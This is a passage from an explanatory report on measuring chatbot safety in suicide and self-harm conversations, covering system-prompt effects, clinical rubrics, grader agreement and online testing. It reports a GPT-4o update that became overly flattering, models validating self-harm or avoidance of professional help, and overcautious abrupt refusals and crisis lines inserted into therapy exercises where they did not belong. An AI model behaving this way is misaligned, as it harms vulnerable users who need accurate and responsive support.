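The average falls by about 15 points, much as it did in the study, and the odds ratio for the averages is 0.55. Most of that fall comes from the middle prompt, because the percentages for the other two can hardly change, even though their odds change by the same factor. Both of the study's figures can therefore be correct, but the percentages are the better guide to how many responses differ between the routes. The 0.09 might also apply only to a reference group, such as one chatbot at one risk level, if the regression estimated separate effects for the rest.

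The confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.10 is narrow because there are 30,000 responses, but they all come from 30 prompts. Repeating a prompt 100 times provides no information about other prompts, so the uncertainty about suicide-related messages in general is probably much larger.

### The effect of Claude's system prompt

Anthropic reports scores with and without its app's system prompt, which isolates the effect of that one layer of the app. The table gives the percentage of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm in which the model behaved appropriately throughout. The figures come from three Anthropic system cards published in 2026, for Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (July) and Fable 5.1 (September).

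| Model | Card | API, no system prompt | With the app's system prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | June | 74 ± 9 | 82 ± 8 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | June | 61 ± 10 | 85 ± 7 | 24 |
| Fable 5 | June | 58 ± 14 | 96 ± 6 | 38 |
| Sonnet 5 | July | 63 ± 10 | 90 ± 6 | 27 |
| Opus 5 | July | 69 ± 9 | 90 ± 9 | 21 |
| Fable 5 | September | 58 ± 14 | 100 | 42 |
| Fable 5.1 | September | 60 ± 14 | 94 ± 7 | 34 |

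In the June card, Sonnet 4.6 had the best score of the three models through the API and the worst with the system prompt, while Fable 5 went from worst to best. The margins of error are wide enough that the order through the API could be due to chance, but Fable 5's lead over Sonnet 4.6 with the system prompt probably isn't. Someone using the API scores to choose a model for the app could easily pick the wrong one.

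Fable 5's score with the system prompt rose from 96 to 100 per cent between June and September, while its API score stayed at 58 per cent. Anthropic updates system prompts on a different schedule from its models, so a revised prompt may have caused the rise. However, the test had only about 50 conversations, so a 4-point rise is a difference of about two conversations and could be due to chance.

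Opus 5's gain may not come entirely from the system prompt, because its API score combines results with and without extended reasoning, while its app score includes only conversations with reasoning. Anthropic tests the Fable models only with reasoning, so that difference can't explain their gains of 34 points or more.

On single messages, there are far fewer failures for the system prompt to correct. With the prompt, Fable 5.1's score for messages about suicide and self-harm rose from 99.30 to 100 per cent. For disordered eating, the failure rate fell from 4.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 shrank to within the margin of error.

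Fable 5.1 was slightly less helpful with the system prompt. It refused 0.45 per cent of harmless requests about suicide and self-harm, such as questions about prevention, compared with none through the API.

A system prompt can also make a model less safe. In simulated conversations about child safety, Sonnet 4.6 behaved appropriately 92 per cent of the time without the app's system prompt and 85 per cent with it, a difference larger than the margin of error. Anthropic's newer models all did better on that test with the prompt than without it.

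Anthropic's policy experts found that the model behind Fable 5 suggested substitutes for self-harm more often than an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and was more likely to give users a diagnosis, such as depression, that they had not mentioned. Anthropic revised the app's system prompt before release, and both problems became less frequent. The revision only partly corrected the model's tendency to validate users' reasons for avoiding professional help. It had less effect on replies that described self-harm as an effective way of coping, a problem Anthropic considered a matter for future training.

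The same weakness appeared in Fable 5.1. Anthropic added an instruction not to describe self-harm as effective, even when the user does so first, but this again solved only part of the problem. Opus 5 gave long, roundabout answers that could overwhelm someone in distress, so Anthropic added instructions to keep replies short where appropriate.

These revisions also make the scores harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote the new instructions to correct faults it had found in its own test conversations. If it then used the same conversations to measure the result, a score of 94 or 96 per cent partly reflects how well the prompt fits the test. The new instructions might help less in conversations that Anthropic's experts have not anticipated.

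### Why the comparisons disagree

In August 2026, Transluce reached a different conclusion from Cantor and colleagues. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to compare their apps with their APIs. It found that models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the APIs, apart from the apps' banners pointing to crisis services.

Transluce's full evaluation was also much broader than the other two studies. It included more than 50,000 conversations, with an average of about ten messages from each side. The simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and automated judges assessed 14 kinds of behaviour.

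| Comparison | Conversations | What it measures | Result for the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | 20 exchanges, mostly about delusions and conspiracies | Strength of harmful and helpful behaviours | Much better for GPT-4o, about the same for GPT-5 |
| Cantor and colleagues | Single prompts about suicide | Whether the response answers directly | Far fewer direct answers to risky prompts |
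| Anthropic | Simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm | Whether the model behaves appropriately throughout | Much better with the app's system prompt |
| Transluce | About ten messages from each side, on suicide, psychosis and mania | 14 behaviours | Not generally safer, apart from banners |

Conversation length could account for some of the disagreement. GPT-4o's advantage in the app was largest in the early exchanges, so a test of single prompts would have measured it at its largest. But Anthropic's results show the opposite pattern. Fable 5.1 gained less than 1 point on single messages and more than 30 points in whole conversations. Length alone therefore can't explain why the studies differ.

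The studies' different definitions of safety probably matter more. A chatbot that flatly refused every high-risk prompt would have a perfect record in Cantor and colleagues' study, but it would do less well on Transluce's evaluation, which also covers whether the chatbot helps the user reach human support. If apps mainly make chatbots more reluctant to answer dangerous questions, Cantor and colleagues would find a large benefit and Transluce a much smaller one.

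Many of the remaining problems Transluce found also arise when a user in distress asks for help with a task, such as writing a farewell note. In Axios' *Study* (2026), Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, says models are not good at detecting the distress behind such requests. An instruction on how to treat people in crisis will not help much if the model doesn't recognise that the user is in one.

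Results also depend on whether a study counts the app's banners as help. Suppose the model refers a suicidal user to human help in 70 per cent of conversations, both in the app and through the API. The app also shows a banner in 90 per cent of conversations, regardless of what the model writes. The app and the API would both score 70 per cent if researchers graded only the model's words, but the app would score 97 per cent, or 1 − (0.3 × 0.1), if they counted help anywhere on the screen.

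Both results would be accurate. The banner helps someone who needs a number to call, but it can't correct a reply that affirms a delusion. Its value also depends on whether people use it, which none of these comparisons measured.

Kirgis and colleagues found a large difference between the app and the API for GPT-4o, but little or none for GPT-5. This may be because OpenAI had trained more of the desired behaviour into GPT-5 itself, leaving less for the app to add. Transluce could compare the app and the API only for models that were still in the apps in 2026. It could test older models, including GPT-4o, only through the API, and it warns that they may have behaved differently in the apps. Its finding that newer models reinforce delusions far less often may therefore exaggerate the improvement for app users, as the API results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 did in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

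Anthropic's results are the hardest to reconcile with Transluce's, because both used simulated conversations and recent models. Transluce's conclusion is about three developers in general, so it could be true even if the app makes a large difference to Claude on suicide and self-harm. Some of the gap could also come from how closely Anthropic's system prompt fits its own test. Testing Anthropic's published system prompt with Transluce's published simulated users, and scoring suicide and self-harm separately, would help explain the gap.

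OpenAI does not routinely publish its mental-health scores both with and without ChatGPT's safeguards. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it published this comparison for one safeguard, safety context. Publishing the same comparison for its other safeguards would let readers see how much of a user's protection depends on the app.

### Apps that other companies build

People can also use the same models through companion apps, school software and therapy apps made by other companies. If a company builds such an app on the Claude API and adds no safeguards, its users get behaviour closer to Fable 5.1's 60 per cent score than to its 94 per cent score. The company's own system prompt could raise or lower that figure. For example, an instruction to play a devoted partner who never judges the user might make the model more likely to validate self-harm, and that effect would not show up in either of Anthropic's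 scores.

Anthropic repeatedly encourages companies that use the API to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress. Its usage policy requires additional safeguards for apps that serve minors. Companies can copy the relevant parts of Claude's published system prompt, but they would still need their own classifier, banner and list of crisis services. They would also have to keep all of these up to date as the models and services change.

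In its June card, Anthropic warned that its model might still refer people with eating disorders to a discontinued helpline run by NEDA, a US eating-disorder charity. The system prompt in Claude's own app instructs the model to refer them to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders instead. Users of another company's app could still get the old referral unless that company had also noticed the problem.

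Even a careful system prompt may not be enough. The prompt in SAFE-Teen lowered the overall failure rate but did not help chatbots respond to indirect signs of suicide risk.

Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* reports that AI therapy apps were frequently no safer than general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, even though many advertise clinical oversight. Common Sense Media rated one of the most popular apps, Wysa, an "unacceptable" risk. Common Sense Media (2026) also cites surveys suggesting that about three in ten teenagers and young adults use AI chatbots or apps for mental-health support.

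Apps that involved licensed professionals were safer. The assessment compared whole products, so it can't separate the effect of those professionals from that of the model, the system prompt and the other safeguards. But a licensed professional can follow up with a user after the conversation ends, which a system prompt can't do.

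## How responses are graded

Tests of crisis responses use at least four definitions of a good reply, so graders could disagree about the same reply. For example, a man might write to a chatbot, "I've been a burden on everyone since I lost my job. How common is suicide among men my age?" The chatbot says it is sorry, gives the national rate for his age group, adds a helpline number and wishes him well.

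| Definition of a good response | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No breach of company policy | Pass, if the policy allows general statistics | The reply contains no instructions or encouragement |
| No direct answer to a dangerous question | Fail, if his first sentence makes the question dangerous | The chatbot gives the figure he asked for |
| A referral to human help | Pass | The reply includes a helpline number |
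| Conduct a clinician would endorse | Probably fail | The chatbot never asks whether he is thinking of suicide himself |

OpenAI's not_unsafe metric uses the policy definition, while Cantor and colleagues counted direct answers when they compared apps with APIs.

If the chatbot had written only "I can't help with that" and a helpline number, the reply would have met every definition except the clinician's. If it had instead asked gently whether he was thinking of suicide and saved the helpline number for its next message, many clinicians would have approved, but a grader looking for a referral would have failed the reply.

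### A clinical rubric step by step

Testing whether clinicians would endorse a response requires turning clinical judgement into questions that a grader can answer. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test that does this for suicide risk. The team developed it at Spring Health, a company that sells mental-health care.

An automated judge reads a whole simulated conversation and answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes or no. The questions cover five dimensions, and those for each dimension begin with the most serious failings. Once the judge finds a failing, it rates that dimension as "high potential for harm" or "suboptimal but low potential for harm" and moves on to the next. It rates a dimension as "best practice" only if it finds no failings. If the user shows no sign of risk, the judge marks the dimensions "not relevant".

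The exchange with the unemployed man would probably fare as follows:

1. **Detecting risk.** Calling himself a burden can be a sign of suicidal thoughts, and the helpline number suggests that the chatbot responded to it. This is best practice.
2. **Asking about it.** The chatbot should ask at least one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts or safety. It asks none, so the rating is high potential for harm.
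3. **Guiding to human care.** The chatbot should give crisis resources and also encourage him to seek professional care and talk to people he trusts. It gives only a number, so the rating is again high potential for harm.
4. **Supportive conversation.** Blaming the user or validating suicidal thinking would count as high potential for harm. This reply is kind but makes no attempt to work with him, so it is probably suboptimal.
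5. **Keeping to the role of an AI.** Diagnosing the user, giving information about methods or encouraging him to rely on AI instead of people would count as high potential for harm. The chatbot only omits a reminder that it is an AI, which is suboptimal.

In an early version, the judge received the whole rubric at once, and Belli and colleagues could not tell why it gave a particular rating. Separate questions let a developer see which failing led to a poor result. Belli and colleagues publish the share of conversations with each rating on each dimension, which gives 20 numbers per chatbot and no overall score. Chatbots are harder to rank this way, but a failure to ask about suicide remains visible even when the result for tone is good.

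The test runs through the API, so crisis banners don't count. The 100 simulated users are public, so a developer could train a model to do well with them in particular.

### How well clinicians and the automated judge agreed

Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of the rubric on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Three clinicians rated each conversation independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement:

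alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 16.96 per cent. If they had handed out the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed on about 72.2 per cent. Alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore 0.77 (1 − 16.96 ÷ 72.2). All three clinicians agreed on 75 per cent of ratings. In more than a quarter of the disagreements between two clinicians, one had chosen "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

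As an automated judge, GPT-4o scored 0.81 for agreement with the clinicians' majority view, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. Overall agreement was strong, but the judges were weaker at finding the most serious failures. Depending on the model, they caught between 77 and 85 per cent of the ratings that clinicians had marked as high potential for harm.

The clinicians' ratings also show how much the definition matters. They rated 53 per cent of conversations as having high potential for harm because the chatbot had not checked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe, but only 15 per cent because it had not referred the user to a specific, valid 24-hour crisis service. Fewer than 2 per cent received that rating because the chatbot had not responded to signs of risk at all.

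All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, trained together on the rubric and received feedback during the study. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the clinicians' agreement. The researchers were also Spring Health employees and held equity in the company. They published the conversations and ratings, so outside clinicians could rate the same conversations.

### What expert disagreement means for a score above 90 per cent

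OpenAI's clinicians agreed with one another less often. In October 2025, OpenAI reported agreement of 71 to 77 per cent on whether a response was desirable, and described this reliability as "fair". OpenAI defined its measure as how often experts reached the same conclusion, which suggests that it did not correct for chance. The comparable figure for Spring Health is therefore 83 per cent, rather than its chance-corrected 0.77, although Spring Health used four possible ratings and OpenAI used two.

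Graders with only two options often agree by chance. If clinicians considered half of the responses undesirable, random verdicts would agree 50 per cent of the time, and agreement of 71 to 77 per cent would become 0.42 to 0.54 after correcting for chance. If they considered only a fifth undesirable, random verdicts would agree 68 per cent of the time, and the corrected figure would be 0.09 to 0.28. When Lee and colleagues checked the judge in MHSafeEval, the automated search for failures, against two experts, raw agreement was 78 to 87 per cent, but the corrected figure was only 0.33 to 0.39.

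OpenAI scored the new GPT-5 at 91 to 97 per cent in its three mental-health areas. An automated judge can produce scores this high by applying one written standard consistently, even if clinicians dispute the standard. But if two clinicians disagree about 25 per cent of replies, at most 75 per cent can satisfy both of them. When they disagree, the judge's verdict can match only one of them, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 87.5 per cent. Clinicians might disagree less about the new model's replies, since OpenAI's figure for clinician disagreement covers responses from several models. Without evidence of that, a score of 92 per cent doesn't mean that a typical clinician would approve of 92 per cent of the replies.

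Disagreement between clinicians has less effect on comparisons between models, provided that the same clinicians grade both. OpenAI's experts found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, and 42 per cent fewer about emotional reliance. A strict clinician and a lenient one could both see an improvement of that size, even if they disagreed about how many answers were still bad.

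Raters can disagree much more than OpenAI's figures suggest. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on eight five-point scales, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Reliability on the individual scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Overall, only about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses.

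Replies about suicidal thoughts were among the most disputed. Their ratings differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The difference is statistically significant but small, so disagreement was a problem across the whole set.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. One looked first for anything that might hurt the user and was usually satisfied if there was nothing. Another wanted replies that would lead the person to seek help. The third gave high marks for professional boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Of the replies that the first psychiatrist scored 4 out of 5 for boundaries, the third scored 96 per cent as 2. Jafari and colleagues point out that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none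 of the psychiatrists holds. Three people are too few to show how common each view is, but more training on the scale would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

Spring Health's rubric avoids this problem by setting a rule that a missing reminder is suboptimal. Graders can easily agree on whether a reminder is there, which helps explain their higher reliability. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when they reanalysed another team's ratings. Corrected agreement was 0.82 on whether a reply named a specific source of help, but 0.64 on whether it directly recognised the risk. High agreement shows that graders can apply a rule consistently, but the rule may still be clinically wrong.

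Automated judges used in place of clinicians can disagree with each other, and a panel of them isn't necessarily more accurate than one. Suhas BN, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, had three models grade the same therapy responses. For therapeutic appropriateness, GPT-5.4 gave an average score of 0.90 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 0.52, so a developer could raise its score by 0.38 just by changing the judge. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares a single judge with a panel of models on responses to users with symptoms of psychosis. The single judge matched human consensus slightly better, although the human graders in that test were not clinical experts.

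### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even when everyone accepts the standard, an automated judge will sometimes misapply it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. It requires two facts about the judge, which researchers estimate by having people grade a sample of the same replies:

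- Sensitivity is the share of bad replies that the judge flags.
- Specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it passes.

The judge's flags include the bad replies it catches and the acceptable ones it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

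If a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity flags 2 per cent of a chatbot's replies, how to interpret that 2 per cent depends heavily on the judge's specificity.

| Specificity | Calculation | Estimated true failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.015 ÷ 0.895 | 1.7% |
| 99% | 0.010 ÷ 0.89 | 1.1% |
| 98% | 0 ÷ 0.88 | 0% |
| 97% | −0.010 ÷ 0.87 | Below zero, which is impossible |

At 99 per cent specificity, 10,000 replies would include about 112 bad ones, of which the judge would catch 101. It would also flag 99 acceptable replies, so about half of its 200 flags would be false alarms. At 98 per cent, false alarms alone could account for every flag. The chatbot may still fail sometimes, because the estimates of the judge's accuracy are uncertain. If the estimated number of bad replies is negative, at least one of the figures must be wrong for these replies, if only by chance.

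Researchers need many human-graded replies to estimate the judge's specificity precisely. If people checked 200 acceptable replies and found that the judge had wrongly flagged two, its estimated specificity would be 99 per cent, with a margin of error from about 96.4 to 99.7 per cent. The chatbot's true failure rate could then be anywhere from zero to 1.9 per cent, even if researchers knew the judge's sensitivity exactly.

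In the Spring Health study, GPT-4o marked 98 of 450 ratings as high potential for harm, while the clinicians' consensus marked 106. The range of sensitivities across the four judges implies that GPT-4o caught between 82 and 90 of those 106. The other 8 to 16 ratings it marked were false alarms among the 344 that the clinicians did not mark as high, so its specificity was about 95 to 98 per cent. A judge with that specificity would flag 2 to 5 per cent of ratings even if clinicians found no high potential for harm in any of the chatbot's responses.

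The correction matters less for deliberately hard tests. If a judge has 90 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity, its missed failures and false alarms cancel out when the true failure rate is about 9 per cent. The measured rate is too high below that point and too low above it. GPT-5's mental-health score of 0.926 corresponds to a flagged rate of 7.4 per cent, and correcting for this judge's errors would lower that to 7.2 per cent. OpenAI's own judge may have a different accuracy, which OpenAI did not publish in the addendum.

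Williams and colleagues found only a few self-harm violations per 100,000 replies in real traffic. Even a judge with 99.99 per cent specificity would wrongly flag about 10 replies in the same number.

Comparing two models is even riskier if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose it flags 2.5 per cent of an old model's replies and 2.0 per cent of a new one's, with 90 per cent sensitivity for both. If its specificity is 99 per cent for the old model and 99.9 per cent for the new one, the true failure rates are 1.7 and 2.1 per cent, so the new model fails more often even though the judge flags it less.

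Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in a test with exam questions, where using one estimate of the judge's accuracy for both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model and treating corrected results with caution when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. The concern also applies to crisis responses. When GPT-4o was the judge in the Spring Health study, its agreement with clinicians was 0.92 on conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3.

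### Whether caution can do harm

A developer whose graders reward refusals and helpline numbers may train a chatbot to use both too readily. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) argues that such responses can cause "abrupt refusal secondary harm". For example, a chatbot might reply warmly to a user who confides in it for an hour, then switch to a scripted warning when the user mentions self-harm. The user may feel rejected or ashamed and be less willing to ask anyone for help again. In psychotherapy, ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment.

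Ni and Yang propose that the chatbot still refuse dangerous requests, but more gradually. It would acknowledge the distress, explain the limit in plain language, offer a choice of safe next steps and help the user plan how to contact someone. Their evidence that abrupt refusals cause harm comes mainly from users' accounts, and they present the proposal as a hypothesis to test.

Judd and colleagues tested whether a chatbot withdraws from users who disclose suicide risk. They asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model. Each message disclosed one new risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a previous attempt. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek support, but it invited them to keep talking in only 14 per cent of its replies. These invitations became rarer as the conversation went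 on. When the user disclosed past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5 per cent in the first exchange and 0.8 per cent in the seventh.

The model's withdrawal conflicts with clinical advice. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. But they tested only one model, and clinicians played the users, so they could not measure whether the withdrawal hurt anyone. Every new message also added a risk factor, so they could not separate the effect of more disclosures from that of a longer conversation.

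Suhas BN and colleagues studied a more specialised setting, exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately stay with a traumatic memory until it becomes less frightening. They gave four models 250 scenarios from such sessions. The models often interrupted the exercise to tell patients that they were safe or to direct their attention back to the room. The automated judges also flagged 274 cases in which a model had inserted crisis lines or emergency advice where it didn't belong. Two of these involved Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 139 involved Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

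These results show that a standard safety response can be wrong in some contexts, but they don't establish that safety training caused the error. The researchers compared four finished models, not the same model before and after safety training. The judges' agreement on therapeutic appropriateness was only 0.27, and the sharp drop reported at "imminent risk" is based on six scenarios. Most chatbot users are also not doing a supervised exposure exercise. A clinician may want the chatbot to offer a crisis line to someone who is alone with suicidal thoughts.

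Developers can also reply that too little caution may lead to a death, while the harm from an awkward refusal is largely unmeasured. OpenAI says it aims to reserve extra caution for the rare conversations where context suggests danger. In those, ChatGPT may calm the situation, refuse to give harmful details or redirect the user to something safer.

The two sides agree on more than it may seem. A single chatbot reply can refuse to discuss suicide methods, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, give a crisis number and continue the conversation. Graders can reward that combination only if they check for each part.

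Graders still have to decide how serious a cold reply is. Under Spring Health's rubric, robotic or repetitive replies have low potential for harm, while failing to provide crisis resources has high potential. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study worried more about a safe reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again". Neither Judd and colleagues nor Suhas BN and colleagues followed real users to see whether they give up in this way. A developer could test this by randomly varying the wording around its crisis referrals and measuring how many people then contact a helpline.

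## Measuring behaviour in real conversations

A developer can also grade its chatbot's replies to actual users. OpenAI calls this online measurement and uses "offline evaluations" for tests on prepared conversations. Online measurement avoids doubts about whether the users are realistic, but conversations relevant to mental-health safety are rare, and the developer has to find them before it can grade them.

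### From live traffic to a failure rate

Suppose a developer wants to know how often its chatbot responds badly to users who show signs of suicide risk. It would probably work in four steps:

1. Run a detector, such as a classifier, over the traffic to flag messages that may show risk.
2. Draw a random sample of the flagged messages if there are too many to review.
3. Have clinicians or a more careful automated judge discard the false alarms and grade the replies to the rest.
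4. Divide the number of bad replies by the number graded.

In a hypothetical sample of a million messages, 500 show risk, in line with OpenAI's estimate of 0.05 per cent. A detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, or about 1,000, so only 29 per cent of its flags are correct. Reviewers discard the false alarms and find that the chatbot responded badly to 8 of the 400, so the developer reports a failure rate of 2 per cent.

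The 100 messages that the detector missed could greatly change this result. They probably only hint at risk, so the chatbot may miss them too. If it responded badly to 20 of them, the true failure rate would be 28 in 500, or 5.6 per cent. To find out, reviewers would have to read a random sample of unflagged messages, of which only about one in 10,000 would show any risk.

Missed cases matter less when a developer compares two models, provided the detector misses about the same share for each. In an A/B test, the developer randomly assigns some users to the new model and the rest to the old one, then compares the failure rates. The difficulty is getting enough data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂ at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the developer needs roughly this many replies from each model:

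n ≈ 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

OpenAI researchers found about 5 self-harm violations per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2's traffic. Starting from that rate, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Violations per 100,000 replies, old model to new | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 470,000 |
| 5 to 7.5 | 1.6 million |
| 5 to 6 | 8.6 million |

ChatGPT has enough traffic to reach any of these sample sizes, but a short test on a small share of users may not. The samples actually need to be larger than this, because replies to the same user tend to be similar.

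### OpenAI's estimated falls of 65 to 80 per cent

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from live traffic that inadequate responses had fallen by 65 per cent each for mental health and self-harm, and by about 80 per cent for emotional reliance. It counted every response that did not fully comply with its guidelines as inadequate, so some may have been merely clumsy.

The mental-health estimate applies only to "challenging conversations" within the traffic, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it picked them. None of the three estimates comes with a margin of error.

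OpenAI also doesn't say whether these were A/B tests or comparisons between two periods. In a comparison between periods, the rate can fall even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Suppose a detector finds 1,000 risky conversations in August, 100 of which go badly. By October the developer has widened the detector to include milder cases, and it finds 2,000 conversations, 110 of which go badly. The failure rate has dropped from 10 to 5.5 per cent, although more conversations went badly. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can greatly change the figures for such rare events.

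The direction of the change is more credible than its size, because clinicians' ratings and OpenAI's offline scores also improved in all three areas.

### Tests and traffic that disagree

Two weeks later, OpenAI published early online results for GPT-5.1 alongside its offline scores. The online results came from A/B tests, and OpenAI warned that their error bars were wide. The table compares each GPT-5.1 model with the version it replaced.

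| Area | Model | Offline score, old to new | Online result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Instant | 0.944 to 0.883 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health | Thinking | 0.466 to 0.684 | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Instant | 0.986 to 0.945 | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance | Thinking | 0.812 to 0.785 | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm | Instant | 0.893 to 0.909 (intent); 0.943 to 0.950 (instructions) | No change, low confidence |
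| Self-harm | Thinking | 0.959 to 0.958 (intent); 0.979 to 0.950 (instructions) | Better, low confidence |

The only high-confidence online result, for emotional reliance with GPT-5.1 Thinking, shows a change in the opposite direction from the offline score. OpenAI explained that its offline conversations are closer to a worst case, whereas online measurement reflects how people are using the model at the time. Both results could therefore be right if a model improved with the many users who are slightly too attached to it but got worse with the few whose long conversations have already gone wrong.

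Simulated and online results disagreed more sharply in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with GPT-5.6. In tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 on self-harm, compared with 0.967 for the June update of GPT-5.5 Instant, which means it broke the policy three times as often. In online experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate, but it did not publish the online rates or the number of conversations they were based on.

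The online experiments may have been too small to detect a difference. Suppose that only 2 per cent of real at-risk conversations are as difficult as the simulated ones, and that the failure rate rises from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent in those but stays at 1 per cent in the rest. The overall rate then rises only from 1.05 to 1.18 per cent. By the formula above, OpenAI would need about 100,000 replies to at-risk users from each model to detect that rise. If one message in 2,000 shows signs of risk, each model would have to handle about 200 million messages.

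Safeguards in the product could also hide a weakness in the model. OpenAI ran the simulated conversations without these safeguards, but people in an online experiment use ChatGPT itself. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT's router handles each message separately and switches models only temporarily (quoted in Willison, 2025). If a similar router was running in August 2026, another model may have answered some of the most worrying messages, and GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness would hardly have shown in the results.

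Alternatively, OpenAI's detector may have missed the same hints that the new model missed, or the simulation may be flawed. A simulated user might respond to the new model's style by pushing harder than a person would. The score on prepared conversations barely moved, which fits that explanation and fits equally well with a real weakness that appears only after several exchanges. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna also scored well below the June update, at 0.911, so the drop is probably not a fluke of one test run.

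The simplest explanation is that the online experiments were too small to detect an increase, because OpenAI had found its A/B tests of GPT-5.1 imprecise. If so, the absence of a measured increase online offers little reassurance about people in long and difficult conversations, whose results hardly affect the average. OpenAI could test this explanation by publishing the margin of error for its online result, and by having both models answer the same sample of real high-risk conversations with routing turned off.

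OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), published in March, reports worse results on self-harm in both prepared conversations and conversations with simulated users, but no increase in undesirable responses in online testing. OpenAI promised to "investigate the disparities between our offline evaluations and online testing". It repeated those words in May, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), and again in August. The mental-health sections of the May and August cards do not report what OpenAI had found in the meantime.

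OpenAI's deployment simulations come closest to an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) uses them to forecast that disallowed mental-health responses would fall from 0.03 to 0.02 per cent of replies. Self-harm was not among the categories with a significant change. These results would be consistent with the model being no worse in ordinary traffic, but the forecast is for the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol and compares it with GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI also used a lenient significance level of 10 per cent for each category, at which chance alone would produce about one "significant" change in every ten categories.

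### Updates after release

Developers change their products between system cards. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. An earlier system card for GPT-4o could not have described the model that people used that week. A week after the release, OpenAI acknowledged that its offline evaluations and A/B tests had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so its online measurements missed the problem too.

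Updates can also make a chatbot safer without much notice. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026 and updated it later in May and on 24 June. The August card includes scores for all three versions, and the table shows them beside the scores from earlier cards. All the scores are for self-harm in conversations with simulated users.

| Model | March card | May card | August card |
|---|---|---|---|
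| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.920 | 0.976 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, at launch | – | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | – | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | – | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | – | 0.901 |

According to the August measurements, 16.1 per cent of ChatGPT's messages failed this test at launch, 14.8 per cent after the May update, 3.3 per cent after the June update and 9.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore worse than the model it replaced but better than the one people had been using seven weeks earlier.

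The release notes gave little reason to expect the June improvement. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that OpenAI presented the May update as making responses easier to read and more natural. According to Tech Dev Notes' *GPT-5.5 Instant Update (2026-06-24)* (2026), the June update improved goal detection, use of context over several turns, handling of complex instructions, shopping results and formatting. Better use of context might have helped in conversations about self-harm, but the changelog summary does not mention them.

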